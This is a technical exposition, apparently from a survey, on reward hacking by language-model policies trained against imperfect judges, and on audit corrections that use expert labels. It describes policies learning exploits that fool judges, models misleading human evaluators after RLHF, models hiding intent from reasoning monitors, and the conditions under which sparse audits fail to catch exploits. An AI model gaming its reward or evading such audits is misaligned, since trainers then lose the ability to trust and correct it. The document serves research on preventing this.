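Exploits gain on correct responses when the update is better aligned with H than with C. The update can also be written in terms of the three groups. Since a = c + h, g equals cC + hH. Since a is also 1 − r, g equals −rR. Adding r times the first expression to a times the second gives g again, because r + a = 1:

g = ar[(C − R) + s(H − C)]

Substituting this into the rate of change gives the main result:

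rate of change of ln(h/c) = ar[(H − C) · (C − R) + s|H − C|²]

The exploit share rises exactly when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call its first term correctness-to-hack leakage. C − R is the direction that favors correct responses over rejected ones, and H − C is the direction that favors exploits over correct responses. If the two point the same way, learning to be correct also promotes exploits. Suppose correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and exploits sound more confident still. Rewarding correct answers then trains the policy to sound confident, which helps exploits most. Leakage can also be negative, when exploits lack the habits that make answers correct.

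The second term, hack bias, comes from the rewards that exploits themselves earn. It is never negative, and it grows with the exploit share. If leakage is negative, there can be a tipping point below which the exploit share shrinks and above which it grows. The three directions change during training, so the tipping point moves, and an exploit share that is growing at one moment may not keep growing.

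The simplest example has one response of each kind, with a separate parameter controlling how likely each is. The rate of change of ln(h/c) is then r(h − c), so exploits gain ground only if they are already more common than correct responses. These are the rates of change for two starting points, per unit of training time:

| Correct, exploit, rejected | Judge's reward | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
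| 20%, 30%, 50% | +0.095 | +0.032 | +0.063 |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | +0.013 | −0.005 | +0.018 |

In the first row, exploits and correct responses both increase as they replace rejected responses. In the second row, few rejected responses remain, and exploits increase partly by replacing correct responses. The judge's reward rises in both cases.

A rising exploit share is therefore not yet overoptimization. Because c = a(1 − s), correctness changes at the rate

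(1 − s) × (rate of change of a) − a × (rate of change of s)

The first part is the gain in correct responses from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift toward exploits. Correctness falls when the loss is larger than the gain. The judge's reward must be rising when this happens, because under this kind of training every change in the parameters increases a.

Moya and colleagues saw this in small simulated policies. When exploits initially made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness improved. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a judge that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts,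 but only 2.2% were correct.

### What the judge's verdicts leave open

If exploits take over in this way, a trainer would want to catch them by analyzing the training run more closely. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what such analysis can guarantee. The first is that, as explained earlier, a trainer can't tell from the training record whether exploits exist. An alarm based on this record alone goes off exactly as often whether or not there are exploits.

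Knowing that exploits exist doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the judge accepts responses A and B, and exactly one of them is correct. Two worlds fit the verdicts:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | correct | exploit |
| Response B | exploit | correct |
| What should happen to A's probability | must not fall | must fall |
| What should happen to B's probability | must fall | must not fall |

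The judge gives A and B the same rewards in both worlds, so training leaves the same record. Any deterministic method that uses only this record gives A the same label in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. If a method guesses at random, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

The third limit concerns control. A trainer who doesn't know which responses are exploits cannot use the record alone to make exploits less likely in both worlds without also making correct responses less likely in at least one. A correction based only on the record changes the policy identically in both worlds, but it would need to lower B's probability and not A's in World 1, and A's and not B's in World 2. Adding a KL penalty doesn't help, because it depends only on the policy and the starting model, which are the same in both worlds.

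The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of correct and wrong answers, but a method can still succeed on a particular task when something else is known about it. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, found a useful stopping signal without using a better judge. They had the policy write responses with the grading rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same responses were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. In four runs, this signal tracked the reference panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop. The rubric-based signal works without verdicts because it uses the rubric's description of what a good answer contains.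 It can suggest when to stop training, but it can't identify which responses are wrong.

### Where the assumptions matter

The analysis assumes that the judge never rejects a correct response. Without this assumption, total correctness includes a fourth group, the correct responses that the judge rejects. Training discourages these responses, and if their share shrinks fast enough, correctness can fall even while exploits become rarer. The growth condition still holds among accepted responses. The three limits also still hold, because allowing more kinds of error only adds to the possible worlds.

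Moya and colleagues also keep the judge and the mix of prompts fixed. If a developer adds tests halfway through, the judge may start rejecting some exploits even though the policy hasn't changed. Changing the mix of prompts can also shift the averages. Even with a fixed mix, the average can improve while results on some prompts get worse.

Exact gradient flow is the least realistic assumption. It assumes infinitely small steps along the true gradient of the average reward. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, takes finite steps and often clips or rescales them. The growth condition is therefore exact only for the idealized process, and the digit experiment shows only that the same pattern can appear under GRPO. The limits on detection and identification do not depend on this assumption, because their proof holds for any training procedure that uses only the judge's verdicts.

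### What audits have to add

An audit that finds response A correct rules out World 2. Audits must therefore provide labels that do not come from the judge, and every kind of response that might contain exploits must have some chance of being audited. If the trainer never audits a kind of response that the judge accepts, it cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only on those responses. Moya and colleagues use audit labels to adjust the direction of each update, but a trainer can also include them in the reward.

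If each response's expected reward equals its expert label, the average reward is c instead of c + h. An exploit then receives a reward of 0, the same as a rejected response. In the second row of the earlier example, where exploits had reached 70%, training on this reward would raise the probability of correct responses at a rate of 0.046 and lower that of exploits at a rate of 0.050.

The training objective, averaged over all prompts, responses and audit draws, would no longer favor the exploit. If a policy learned it anyway, the audits actually drawn might have given a poor estimate of that average, the optimizer might have turned correct average rewards into updates that still favored the exploit, or the expert might have approved the exploit. Gao and colleagues ruled out the last possibility by using a simulated expert that was right by definition, but they point out that people sometimes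 choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

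## The audit correction and why its expected reward is right

Using the expert label, G, as the reward for audited responses and the judge's score, J, for all others barely changes the expected reward when audits are rare. Since Z is 1 for an audited response and 0 for any other, this reward is J + Z(G − J). Z equals 1 with probability ρ, so the average over the audit draw is J + ρ(G − J). At an audit rate of 1%, an exploit with a judge's score of 1 and an expert label of 0 would still receive 0.99 on average, so training would reinforce it almost as strongly as it would without audits.

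### Deriving the correction

The obvious rule applies the gap between the two verdicts, G − J, only a fraction ρ of the time. Dividing the gap by ρ makes up for the missing occasions:

corrected reward = J + (Z/ρ)(G − J)

After the policy has written a response and the judge has scored it, J and G are fixed numbers and only Z is random. Z has an average of ρ, so Z/ρ has an average of 1:

E[corrected reward] = J + 1 × (G − J) = G

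The judge's score cancels out. The derivation uses nothing about the judge's accuracy, so the result holds as well for a judge that the policy has learned to exploit as for a good one. With verdicts of 0 and 1 and an audit rate of 1%, there are four cases:

| Response | J | G | Reward if unaudited | Reward if audited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 0 | +1 | −99 | 0 |
| Correct, accepted | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
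| Correct, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 | +100 | 1 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unaudited exploit earns +1. An audit adds 100 times the gap of −1 between the expert label and the judge's score, so an audited exploit earns 1 − 100 = −99. The expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, which is the expert label. When the judge and the expert agree, audits don't change the reward.

### From the reward to the update

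The plain policy gradient multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability. That gradient depends on the response and the current parameters but not on the audit draw, so averaging over the draw replaces the corrected reward with G and changes nothing else. The expected update is therefore the same as if experts had labeled every response.

Subtracting the group mean does not disturb this, because the mean is only a sum of rewards divided by a constant. Take the earlier group with judge's scores 1, 1, 0, 0, in which the second response is really wrong, and an audit rate of 1%. The judge and the expert agree on the other three responses, so only the draw for the second one matters. These are the centered advantages:

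| Draw for response 2 | Response 1 (correct) | Response 2 (exploit) | Responses 3 and 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited (99%) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Audited (1%) | +25.5 | −74.5 | +24.5 |
| Average | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The advantages match those the group would get from four expert labels, but only when averaged over draws. An audit of the exploit also affects the other responses in the group. Responses 3 and 4 are wrong, but when the exploit earns −99, they end up far above the group mean, and that update makes them more likely.

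Li and colleagues prove the general result for centered advantages, and their proof doesn't require independent audit draws. A trainer can draw separately for each response or once for a whole group. As long as each response keeps the same chance of an audit, this choice affects only the noise in the gradient, not its expected value.

The same reweighting can target a value other than the expert label. In one design by Li and colleagues, a passing response earns 1.2, and exploits are meant to earn −0.8 on average. At an audit rate of 28%, a caught exploit must then earn 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94.

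### How much noise the correction adds

Z has variance ρ(1 − ρ). The corrected reward multiplies Z by (G − J)/ρ, and multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The J in front is fixed and adds nothing. So:

variance = ρ(1 − ρ) × (G − J)²/ρ² = (1 − ρ)/ρ × (G − J)²

For the exploit at a 1% audit rate, the variance is 0.99/0.01 × 1 = 99, so the standard deviation is about 10. The trainer wants the policy to learn the difference in reward between a correct response and a wrong one, which is 1.

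The judge enters the formula only through the gap. A better judge therefore reduces the noise without changing the average. The table below compares a judge that gives the exploit the full score of 1 with a judge that gives it 0.2. The average reward is 0 in every case.

| Audit rate | Audited reward, J = 1 | Variance, J = 1 | Audited reward, J = 0.2 | Variance, J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
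| 20% | −4 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.16 |
| 5% | −19 | 19 | −3.8 | 0.76 |
| 1% | −99 | 99 | −19.8 | 3.96 |

A trainer could also drop the judge by setting J to 0 for every response. The reward would then be G/ρ for audited responses and 0 for the rest, and its average would still be G. Whether the judge reduces the variance depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose half of all responses are correct and the judge is wrong about 5% of all responses. At a 1% audit rate, the average variance per response is 0.05 × 99, or about 5, with the judge and 0.5 × 99, or about 50, without it.

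Exploitation reverses the comparison. If 70% of responses are exploits and only 20% are correct, the average variance is 69 with the judge and 20 without it. The corrected reward is still right on average, but using the judge now makes it noisier.

A trainer can limit this damage by scaling the judge's score with a weight λ:

λJ + (Z/ρ)(G − λJ)

The average is G for any λ that the trainer fixes before the draw. In the exploited case, a weight of 0.22 gives the lowest average variance, about 15, so using the judge partially is better than using it fully or ignoring it.

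Statisticians call this device a control variate, a helper quantity that has a known average and correlates with the quantity they want to estimate. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use one to learn from a few hard-to-collect experiences in a real environment and many easily generated ones in an inaccurate simulator. They restate the standard result that, with the best weight on the helper, a correlation of r leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.5 leaves 75%.

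The variance reduction depends on the square of the correlation, so a proxy with a negative correlation to the true reward can help as much as one with a positive correlation of the same strength. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, tested an extreme case on a simulated control task, where the reward in the low-fidelity environment was the negative of the true reward. Their method could still learn effectively.

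### Where the idea comes from

Dividing by the chance of selection began in survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, considered surveys that select some units with higher probability than others. Suppose a survey includes each large farm with probability 1/2 and each small one with probability 1/10. Each large farm in the sample then represents two farms, and each small one represents ten. To get an unbiased estimate of the total harvest, the surveyor divides each sampled farm's harvest by its chance of selection and adds up the results. Horvitz and Thompson also discussed how to choose the probabilities using a supplementary variable, something the surveyor already knows about every unit. In an audit, the judge's score could be that variable.

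Their estimator doesn't use predictions. Applied to audits, it is the version without a judge, which assigns G/ρ to audited responses and 0 to the others. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao added predictions in 1994, for regressions in which some explanatory variables were missing for some subjects. They added a term to the weighted complete records that uses the data observed for every subject, which reduces the noise without introducing bias.

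Dudík, Langford and Li applied the method to decisions in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). A website that shows a visitor one advertisement records the visitor's reaction to that one only. To estimate how well a different rule for choosing advertisements would do, they use a model to predict the reward from each advertisement. They then correct the prediction for the advertisement shown by adding the model's error (the recorded reward minus the predicted reward), divided by the probability of showing that advertisement. This is the audit correction, with the model as the judge and the recorded reward as the expert label.

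Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is for cases where labels are scarce and machine predictions are plentiful. It estimates an average by adding the mean prediction over all the data to the mean error (label minus prediction) on a labelled sample. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 responses, and an expert checks a random 200 of the 10,000 and finds 60 that the judge wrongly accepted and none that it wrongly rejected. The mean error is −60/200 = −0.3, so the estimated share of correct responses is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 40%.

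The standard error of that estimate is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 expert labels alone, because the judge errs too often to add much precision. If it had erred on only 5% of responses, the standard error would have been 1.5 points.

### Double robustness

Statisticians call estimators of this family doubly robust, because they are right if either of two ingredients is right. For audits, the ingredients are the audit probabilities and the judge. Suppose the trainer divides by ρ, but experts really check the response with probability ρ′. The average of Z is then ρ′, and the average corrected reward misses G by

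(ρ′/ρ − 1) × (G − J)

This is a product, so it is zero if either the probabilities are right (ρ′ = ρ) or the judge is right (J = G). If the trainer divides by 1% but an exploit is actually audited 0.5% of the time, the exploit keeps half of its undeserved reward and earns +0.5 on average. If it is actually audited 2% of the time, it earns −1 on average.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, prove the corresponding theorem for fine-tuning a language model on texts that readers have rated. Their estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities of assigning texts to readers or the model that predicts ratings is correct. In a randomized experiment, the experimenter sets the assignment probabilities and so knows them, which makes the estimate unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong. A trainer who uses a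 random number generator to decide when to audit also sets the probabilities, and so meets the same condition.

A doubly robust correction gives the right expected reward if either the judge or the audit probabilities are accurate. This helps less here than the name suggests, because an exploit is by definition a response the judge gets wrong. On exploits, where a trainer needs the correction, the expected reward depends on the audit probabilities being right.

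Other training methods may have to estimate both people's preferences and the probability of each response. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Their estimate converges to the right value if either their model of people's preferences or their model of the policy that wrote the responses is correct. When that policy is unknown, for instance because the responses came from several language models, they estimate its probabilities from the data. They also cap very large weights to stabilize training.

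### Uses in evaluation and training

Evaluation is the easier application, because the models stay the same while the evaluator collects more labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to leaderboards that rank language models by human votes. Votes are scarce enough to leave the rankings very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, could have held any rank from 1 to 29, given the data.

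Their method has a language model predict human preferences on a large set of prompts that have no votes. It then corrects the predictions with the real votes, dividing each by the site's probability of choosing that pair of models. A weight like λ, estimated from the data, shrinks the contribution of a judge that predicts badly. In experiments with synthetic data, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision.

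A correction can be applied to the reward or directly to the training update, and Moya and colleagues apply it to the update. To estimate the gradient of the exploit probability, they divide each audited exploit's gradient term by the audit probability and average over all responses, counting unaudited and correct responses as zero. If the judge never rejects a correct response, subtracting this estimate from the judge's gradient is the same as training on the corrected reward. Before subtracting, however, they remove the component of the estimate that lies along the judge's gradient, so that the correction doesn't slow the growth in accepted responses. They also choose the strength of the correction separately.

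Wang and colleagues instead impose a penalty during audits, sized so that the audit probability times the penalty is always 1. The penalty at a 2% audit rate is therefore ten times the penalty at a 20% rate. The expected penalty is the same at both rates, but it is noisier at 2%.

### Audit probabilities

The guarantee holds only if every response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Some real designs break this rule. Moya and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, never audit responses that the judge rejected. A response with no chance of an audit keeps the judge's score as its expected reward. For a rejected response, this means at worst that a correct answer goes unrewarded, which usually does less harm than rewarding an exploit.

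A zero audit probability is more dangerous for accepted responses. If a trainer audits only the ten most suspicious responses in each step, an exploit that looks ordinary always keeps its full reward. Giving every other accepted response a small chance of being audited makes the expected reward right again, but individual rewards become extreme. At a chance of 0.1%, a caught exploit earns −999.

Skipping the random checks is safe only with a perfect judge. Sargent and colleagues prove a version of this for leaderboards, where a site cannot let its random sampling shrink to zero and still get reliable rankings unless the judge predicts human votes perfectly.

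The audit probability used in the correction must be accurate as well as above zero. If an expert runs out of time and returns some responses unchecked, the real audit rate is lower than the assumed one, and the policy keeps part of the reward for its exploits. The trainer can fix this by counting the finished audits and dividing the correction by the real rate, provided that the unfinished audits are a random selection.

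### Independence of the draw

Audited responses are often not a random selection. Their selection must not depend on anything the policy can influence unless the trainer records it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version of this condition, which is that the chance of obtaining a label may depend on features that are always visible but, given those features, must not depend on the hidden true label. A trainer may therefore audit long responses more often than short ones, or low-scoring responses more often than high-scoring ones, and divide each gap between the expert's and judge's scores by the probability that the response was audited.

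A policy gains nothing on average by writing the kinds of responses that experts seldom check, as long as the trainer knows the audit rates. A response with a tenth of the usual chance of an audit gets a correction ten times as large if it is audited. But the expected reward can be wrong when audit rates differ in ways that nobody records. Suppose experts give up on half of the very long responses in their sample, and the trainer treats these as unaudited. A long exploit then earns +0.5 on average and a short one earns 0, so training favors long exploits.

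If the policy could tell from the prompt that an audit was coming, it could learn to answer honestly on those prompts and exploit the judge on the others. Drawing Z with a fresh random number after the response is complete prevents this. Unfinished audits are harder to deal with, because the trainer has to find out which features made the expert give up. The trainer can avoid this by sending those responses to another expert with more time.

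### Expert error

The correction replaces the judge's verdicts with the expert's, so the expert's mistakes carry over into the expected reward. Random mistakes do limited harm, for the same reason that random noise in a judge does.

Systematic mistakes by the expert are worse, because an exploit that also fools the expert earns +1 with or without an audit, and auditing more often doesn't lower its reward. The correction does lower the average reward of exploits that fool only the judge, so training on the corrected reward favors exploits that fool both.

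*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that training can produce responses that fool people. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and its programs were correct. After standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, they judged the models' responses correct more often, but the responses were not correct more often. The share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators ran.

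If the strong check is an automated expert with blind spots, Li and colleagues expect training to push a policy toward those blind spots too. They cite earlier work in which training against a monitor that read a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intent. Their own experiments can't test this expectation, because their strong checks are programs that they treat as reliable.

With the labor needed to spend one minute on every response, experts can spend a hundred minutes on each response in a 1% sample. That gives them time to run a program on many more inputs or look up every source. The extra time should help most with mistakes caused by haste, which may include many of those Wen and colleagues observed. It won't help when the instructions are at fault, as with the rubric in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments.

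A trainer also cannot fully replace expert labels with something cheaper. Dong and colleagues study a mix of free labels from AI models, cheap human judgments about which of two AI labels is closer to the truth, and expensive true labels. The cheap judgments can make an estimate more precise for the same budget. But if the share of true labels is negligible, the estimate does not converge to the right value, no matter how much other data there is.

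### Linear use of the reward

The derivation also assumes that the reward enters the update linearly, which is not true in many training setups. The original GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the audit draw. Li and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee for the expected gradient. They add that even when the gradient is unbiased, the guarantee does not hold for the change in the parameters under gradient clipping or adaptive optimizers, which rescale each step according to the size of the gradients.

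A trainer can satisfy the assumption for the gradient by using centered advantages. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all possible audit draws for one fixed policy.

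## Why an unbiased correction can be too weak to stop an exploit

At an audit rate of 1%, exploits earn zero on average only because a rare −99 offsets about 99 rewards of +1. But the trainer updates the policy after every step, usually long before the −99 arrives, and each update changes how often exploits appear in the next step. The calculations below illustrate the size of this effect, first within one update and then over a whole run, using assumed numbers rather than published results.

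### Signal and noise in one update

Suppose each training step has 256 responses, as in the runs of Lyu and colleagues, and the exploit rate and audit rate are both 1%. The judge gives exploits a score of 1, and the expert gives them 0. An average step then contains 2.56 exploits, and experts audit about one exploit every 39 steps. Over those 39 steps the policy writes about 100 exploits. The 99 unaudited ones each earn a reward of 1 and the audited one earns −99, so the rewards add up to 0.

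Hardly any single step looks like this average:

| What happens in the step | Share of steps | Average total reward of its exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes no exploits | 7.6% | 0 |
| It writes exploits, and experts audit none of them | 89.8% | +2.75 |
| Experts audit at least one exploit | 2.5% | −98 |
| All steps | 100% | 0 |

In nine steps out of ten, the policy gets the full reward for its exploits, with no correction. As long as the other responses in the group earn less than 1 on average, the updates in these steps make the exploits more likely, even though exploits earn no net reward when averaged over all steps.

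The mean reward of the whole step shows the same imbalance. Because 1% of the responses earn 1 when they should earn 0, the judge overstates the mean by 0.01. This is the signal that the audits should supply. The noise comes from the random choice of responses to audit. By the variance formula for the corrected reward, each exploit contributes a variance of 99, so the standard error of the mean is √(0.01 × 99/256), or about 0.062. The noise in one step is therefore six times the signal. In general, for low audit rates:

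signal / noise = h / √(h(1 − ρ)/(ρN)) ≈ √(Nρh)

N is the number of responses per step, so Nρh is the expected number of audited exploits per step. Here it is 0.0256, and its square root, the signal-to-noise ratio, is 0.16. To make the signal twice the noise, a trainer needs about four audited exploits, which would take 156 steps at this exploit rate.

The noise is also lopsided, which the standard error doesn't show. The correction to the mean reward is exactly zero in 97.5% of steps and about −0.39 in nearly all the others. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that the quality of an update depends on its probability of going in a bad direction, and that variance alone is a poor guide. They constructed a small decision problem in which the method with the lowest variance can settle on a worse option, while a noisier method always finds the best one. By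 their standard, the correction in this example goes wrong about 90% of the time. Moya and colleagues similarly note that small audit probabilities produce large weights in their own audit correction, so an individual correction may fail to oppose exploits even though the estimate is right on average.

### The race between exploits and audits

A trainer could wait 156 steps if the exploit rate stayed at 1%, but the rate usually rises through a feedback loop. Unaudited exploits earn rewards, and the hack bias that Moya and colleagues identified grows with the exploit share.

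The simplest model of this is exponential growth. Let the exploit rate start at h0 and grow at a rate g per step:

h(t) = h0 · e^(gt)

Experts audit Nρh(t) exploits per step on average. Adding these up from the start of training until the exploit rate reaches h gives the expected number of exploits audited so far:

M = Nρ(h − h0)/g

Each audit draw is independent and each one is unlikely to hit an exploit, so the chance that experts have not yet audited any is about e^(−M). The rise in the exploit rate before the first audited exploit, h − h0, therefore follows an exponential distribution. Its mean is the value at which M equals 1, so:

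expected exploit rate at the first audited exploit = h0 + g/(Nρ)

When g = 0.1, the exploit rate grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every ten steps. At an audit rate of 1%, experts check 25.6 responses in those ten steps. The expected rise is one divided by this number, about 4 percentage points. At an audit rate of 0.1%, they check only 2.56 responses, and the expected rise is about 39 points.

The exploit's starting rate hardly affects the result. A rarer exploit takes longer to grow, but it is roughly as common by the time an expert first sees an example of it.

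At 39 points the approximation starts to fail, because growth slows as fewer non-exploit responses remain to be replaced. If growth is logistic, slowing in proportion to the share of responses that are not yet exploits, the expected rise from a very low starting rate is 1/(1 + Nρ/g). This gives 28 points at the 0.1% audit rate and 3.8 at the 1% rate, so the simple formula is accurate when the rise is small. Even with this slower growth, in 17% of runs at the 0.1% audit rate, exploits would make up more than half of all responses before the first one was audited.

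Plant scientists use the same formula for epidemics. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015) showed in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen* that the share of plants infected when an epidemic is first discovered is, on average, the epidemic's growth rate divided by the sampling rate. They found the rule robust in spatial epidemic models and in data from real epidemics. An exploit spreads through updates to shared parameters rather than from plant to plant, so this result supports the mathematics of sampling more than any particular growth curve for exploits.

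Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, describe the spread around that average with an exponential distribution. At a 1% audit rate, this implies that the exploit rate rises by more than 11.7 points in one run out of twenty. In their model, the expected level at discovery doubles if inspectors recognize only half of the infected plants they see. A delay of λ days before an infection is detectable multiplies the level by e^(gλ), where g is the daily growth rate. The disease they studied in British rhododendrons spread at 0.33% a day, so an 11-day delay would raise the level by only 4%. If an exploit grew at 10% per training step, continuing to train for 11 steps while an expert works would triple its level.

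A growth rate of 0.1 may be too pessimistic for the earliest stage. In Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, the winning pattern collected rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times its initial rate before exploitation began. Steady exponential growth of about 2% to 3.5% per step would produce those figures in the runs where exploitation began at step 60. With growth that slow and a 1% audit rate, the expected rise would be only about 1 point.

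A simpler comparison doesn't depend on the growth curve. At an audit rate of ρ, the policy writes an average of 1/ρ exploits for each one that experts audit. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation began after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. At an audit rate of 1%, the chance that experts would have audited none of these is 10% for 234 responses and close to zero for 804. At 0.1%, the chances are 79% and 45%.

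### Corrections that arrive late

The first audited exploit may not stop the policy from learning to exploit the judge. At a 1% audit rate, its reward is −99 whether it comes after 20 exploits or after 300. In one run out of twenty it comes after about 300, and a single correction does not undo that many rewards. Other runs get an early audit and penalize the exploit too heavily. The expected update is right at every policy a run passes through, but drifting toward the exploit changes what the next update can do.

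A late correction is weaker because the expected policy-gradient update shrinks as the policy nears certainty. Consider a policy with only two choices, an exploit and a correct response, and one parameter that sets the log-odds between them. Even if experts label every response perfectly, the expected update lowers the log-odds of the exploit at a rate proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of the exploit. This product is 0.25 when h is 50% and 0.0099 when h is 99%. As a result, returning to 50% takes about 8 times as long from an exploit rate of 99% as from 90%, and about 76 times as long from 99.9% as from 90%.

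GRPO has a version of the same problem. If 99% of responses are exploits, 92% of groups of eight consist entirely of exploits. Even if experts labeled all eight responses in such a group, the rewards would be equal and produce no update. Li and colleagues prove that, with their audits, checking every response in a group of accepted exploits does not push the policy away from them, even with an extra penalty, because every response receives the same penalty.

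Auditing only one of the eight exploits gives it a reward of −99, while the other seven keep +1, so the mean is −11.5. The audited exploit then has a centered advantage of −87.5, and each of the others has +12.5. These advantages sum to zero, so the update mostly moves probability from the audited exploit to the other seven. The policy can learn to be correct only from groups that contain a correct response.

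Chung and colleagues show how a policy can lose that opportunity even when every update is unbiased. They used a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two options, here worth 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so both options earned more than the baseline and each became more likely whenever the policy chose it. They trained 100 policies for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the policies ended up on the worthless option. Each time a policy chose that option, it had fewer chances to discover that the other was better.

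Their bandit setting is harsher than usual because they use the natural policy gradient, which rescales updates so that the policy commits faster. They prove that the plain gradient converges in the same problem. Their baseline of −1 is also unusual. But an unaudited exploit is in a similar position, because its reward is above its group's average and each appearance makes the next one more likely.

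Training can also end before experts audit any exploit. At an exploit rate of 1% and an audit rate of 0.1%, a run of 300 steps produces 768 exploits, of which experts would audit 0.77 on average. If the exploit rate stayed constant, 46% of such runs would end without an audited exploit. In those runs, every exploit would earn the reward the judge gave it, as if there were no audits. In the remaining runs, at least one exploit would earn −999. The average reward for an exploit across all runs would be correct, but a developer usually trains and releases only one policy.

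### One audited response and the rest of its class

An audit judges one text, and all the tokens in that text share the same advantage, so a penalty for one line that tampers with the tests falls mostly on the rest of the program. Moya and colleagues note that the gradient that suppresses a set of audited exploits need not point in the same direction as the one that suppresses all exploits.

For example, suppose each exploit's gradient has a part that all exploits share, with length 1, and a part specific to its own wording, with length 3, and that the specific parts of different exploits are unrelated. After 39 steps with 99 unaudited exploits and one audited exploit, the shared parts add up to 99 − 99 = 0, as the correction intends, but the specific parts don't cancel. Those of the 99 unaudited exploits point in different directions, so they add up to a length of only 3 × √99, or about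 30. The audited exploit contributes 99 × 3, or 297, all in one direction, which leaves a large push against the wording of that one response.

Auditing more exploits brings the average gradient closer to the direction they share. In a single audited exploit, the shared part accounts for 10% of the gradient's squared length. Averaging over nine audited exploits shrinks the length of the individual part by a factor of three, so the shared part then accounts for half of the squared length.

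The 3 to 1 ratio is a guess, and it surely varies between exploits. Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to write stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens. These responses are very similar, so a penalty on one should carry over to most of the others. For long programs or medical answers, the part specific to each response is probably much larger.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this noise. They tested a rule that audited only part of each group. On average, it pushed against exploits more strongly than their standard method, which audits whole groups, but it suppressed them less well in training. When they examined single updates, they found that a lot of noise came from which of several similar exploits received the penalty, although they could not establish that this caused the worse result. In one of their two environments, unbiased corrections reduced exploits but left the policy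 less accurate than a biased, less noisy design did.

### Smaller steps as a remedy

All of these difficulties come from noise that averages zero, and such noise should cancel if the policy changes slowly enough. Suppose a trainer cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to one hundredth of its original value and trains for 100 times as many steps. The total signal stays the same, but the total noise falls to a tenth (√100 × 1/100) because independent errors partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over many tiny steps, the policy closely follows the path it would have taken if experts had labeled every response. This is the central idea of stochastic approximation, the theory of reaching a goal through noisy steps.

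A standard bound, which Chung and colleagues quote, gives the same idea for one step. If S is the squared length of the true gradient, V the variance of its estimate, α the step size and L a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, then:

expected improvement ≥ (α − Lα²/2) · S − (Lα²/2) · V

The noise term shrinks with the square of the step size, but the main part of the improvement shrinks only in proportion to it. A small enough step therefore helps on average, however large V is.

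For bandits, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that a constant learning rate is enough to reach the best option, without reducing the noise. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that any constant learning rate works, however large. The proof splits each parameter's movement into its expected change (progress) and a random remainder (noise). As the policy approaches certainty about one option, its updates to that option shrink, so it never stops sampling the alternatives. Over time the accumulated progress outgrows the accumulated noise. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result, under some conditions, to policies whose options share parameters through fixed features.

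The two-option theorem covers a simple version of the audit problem, with one correct response, one exploit and an audit rate of 1%. The corrected rewards lie between −99 and +1 and have the right averages, which is all the theorem requires, so the policy will settle on the correct response with probability 1. The same is true at an audit rate of one in a million.

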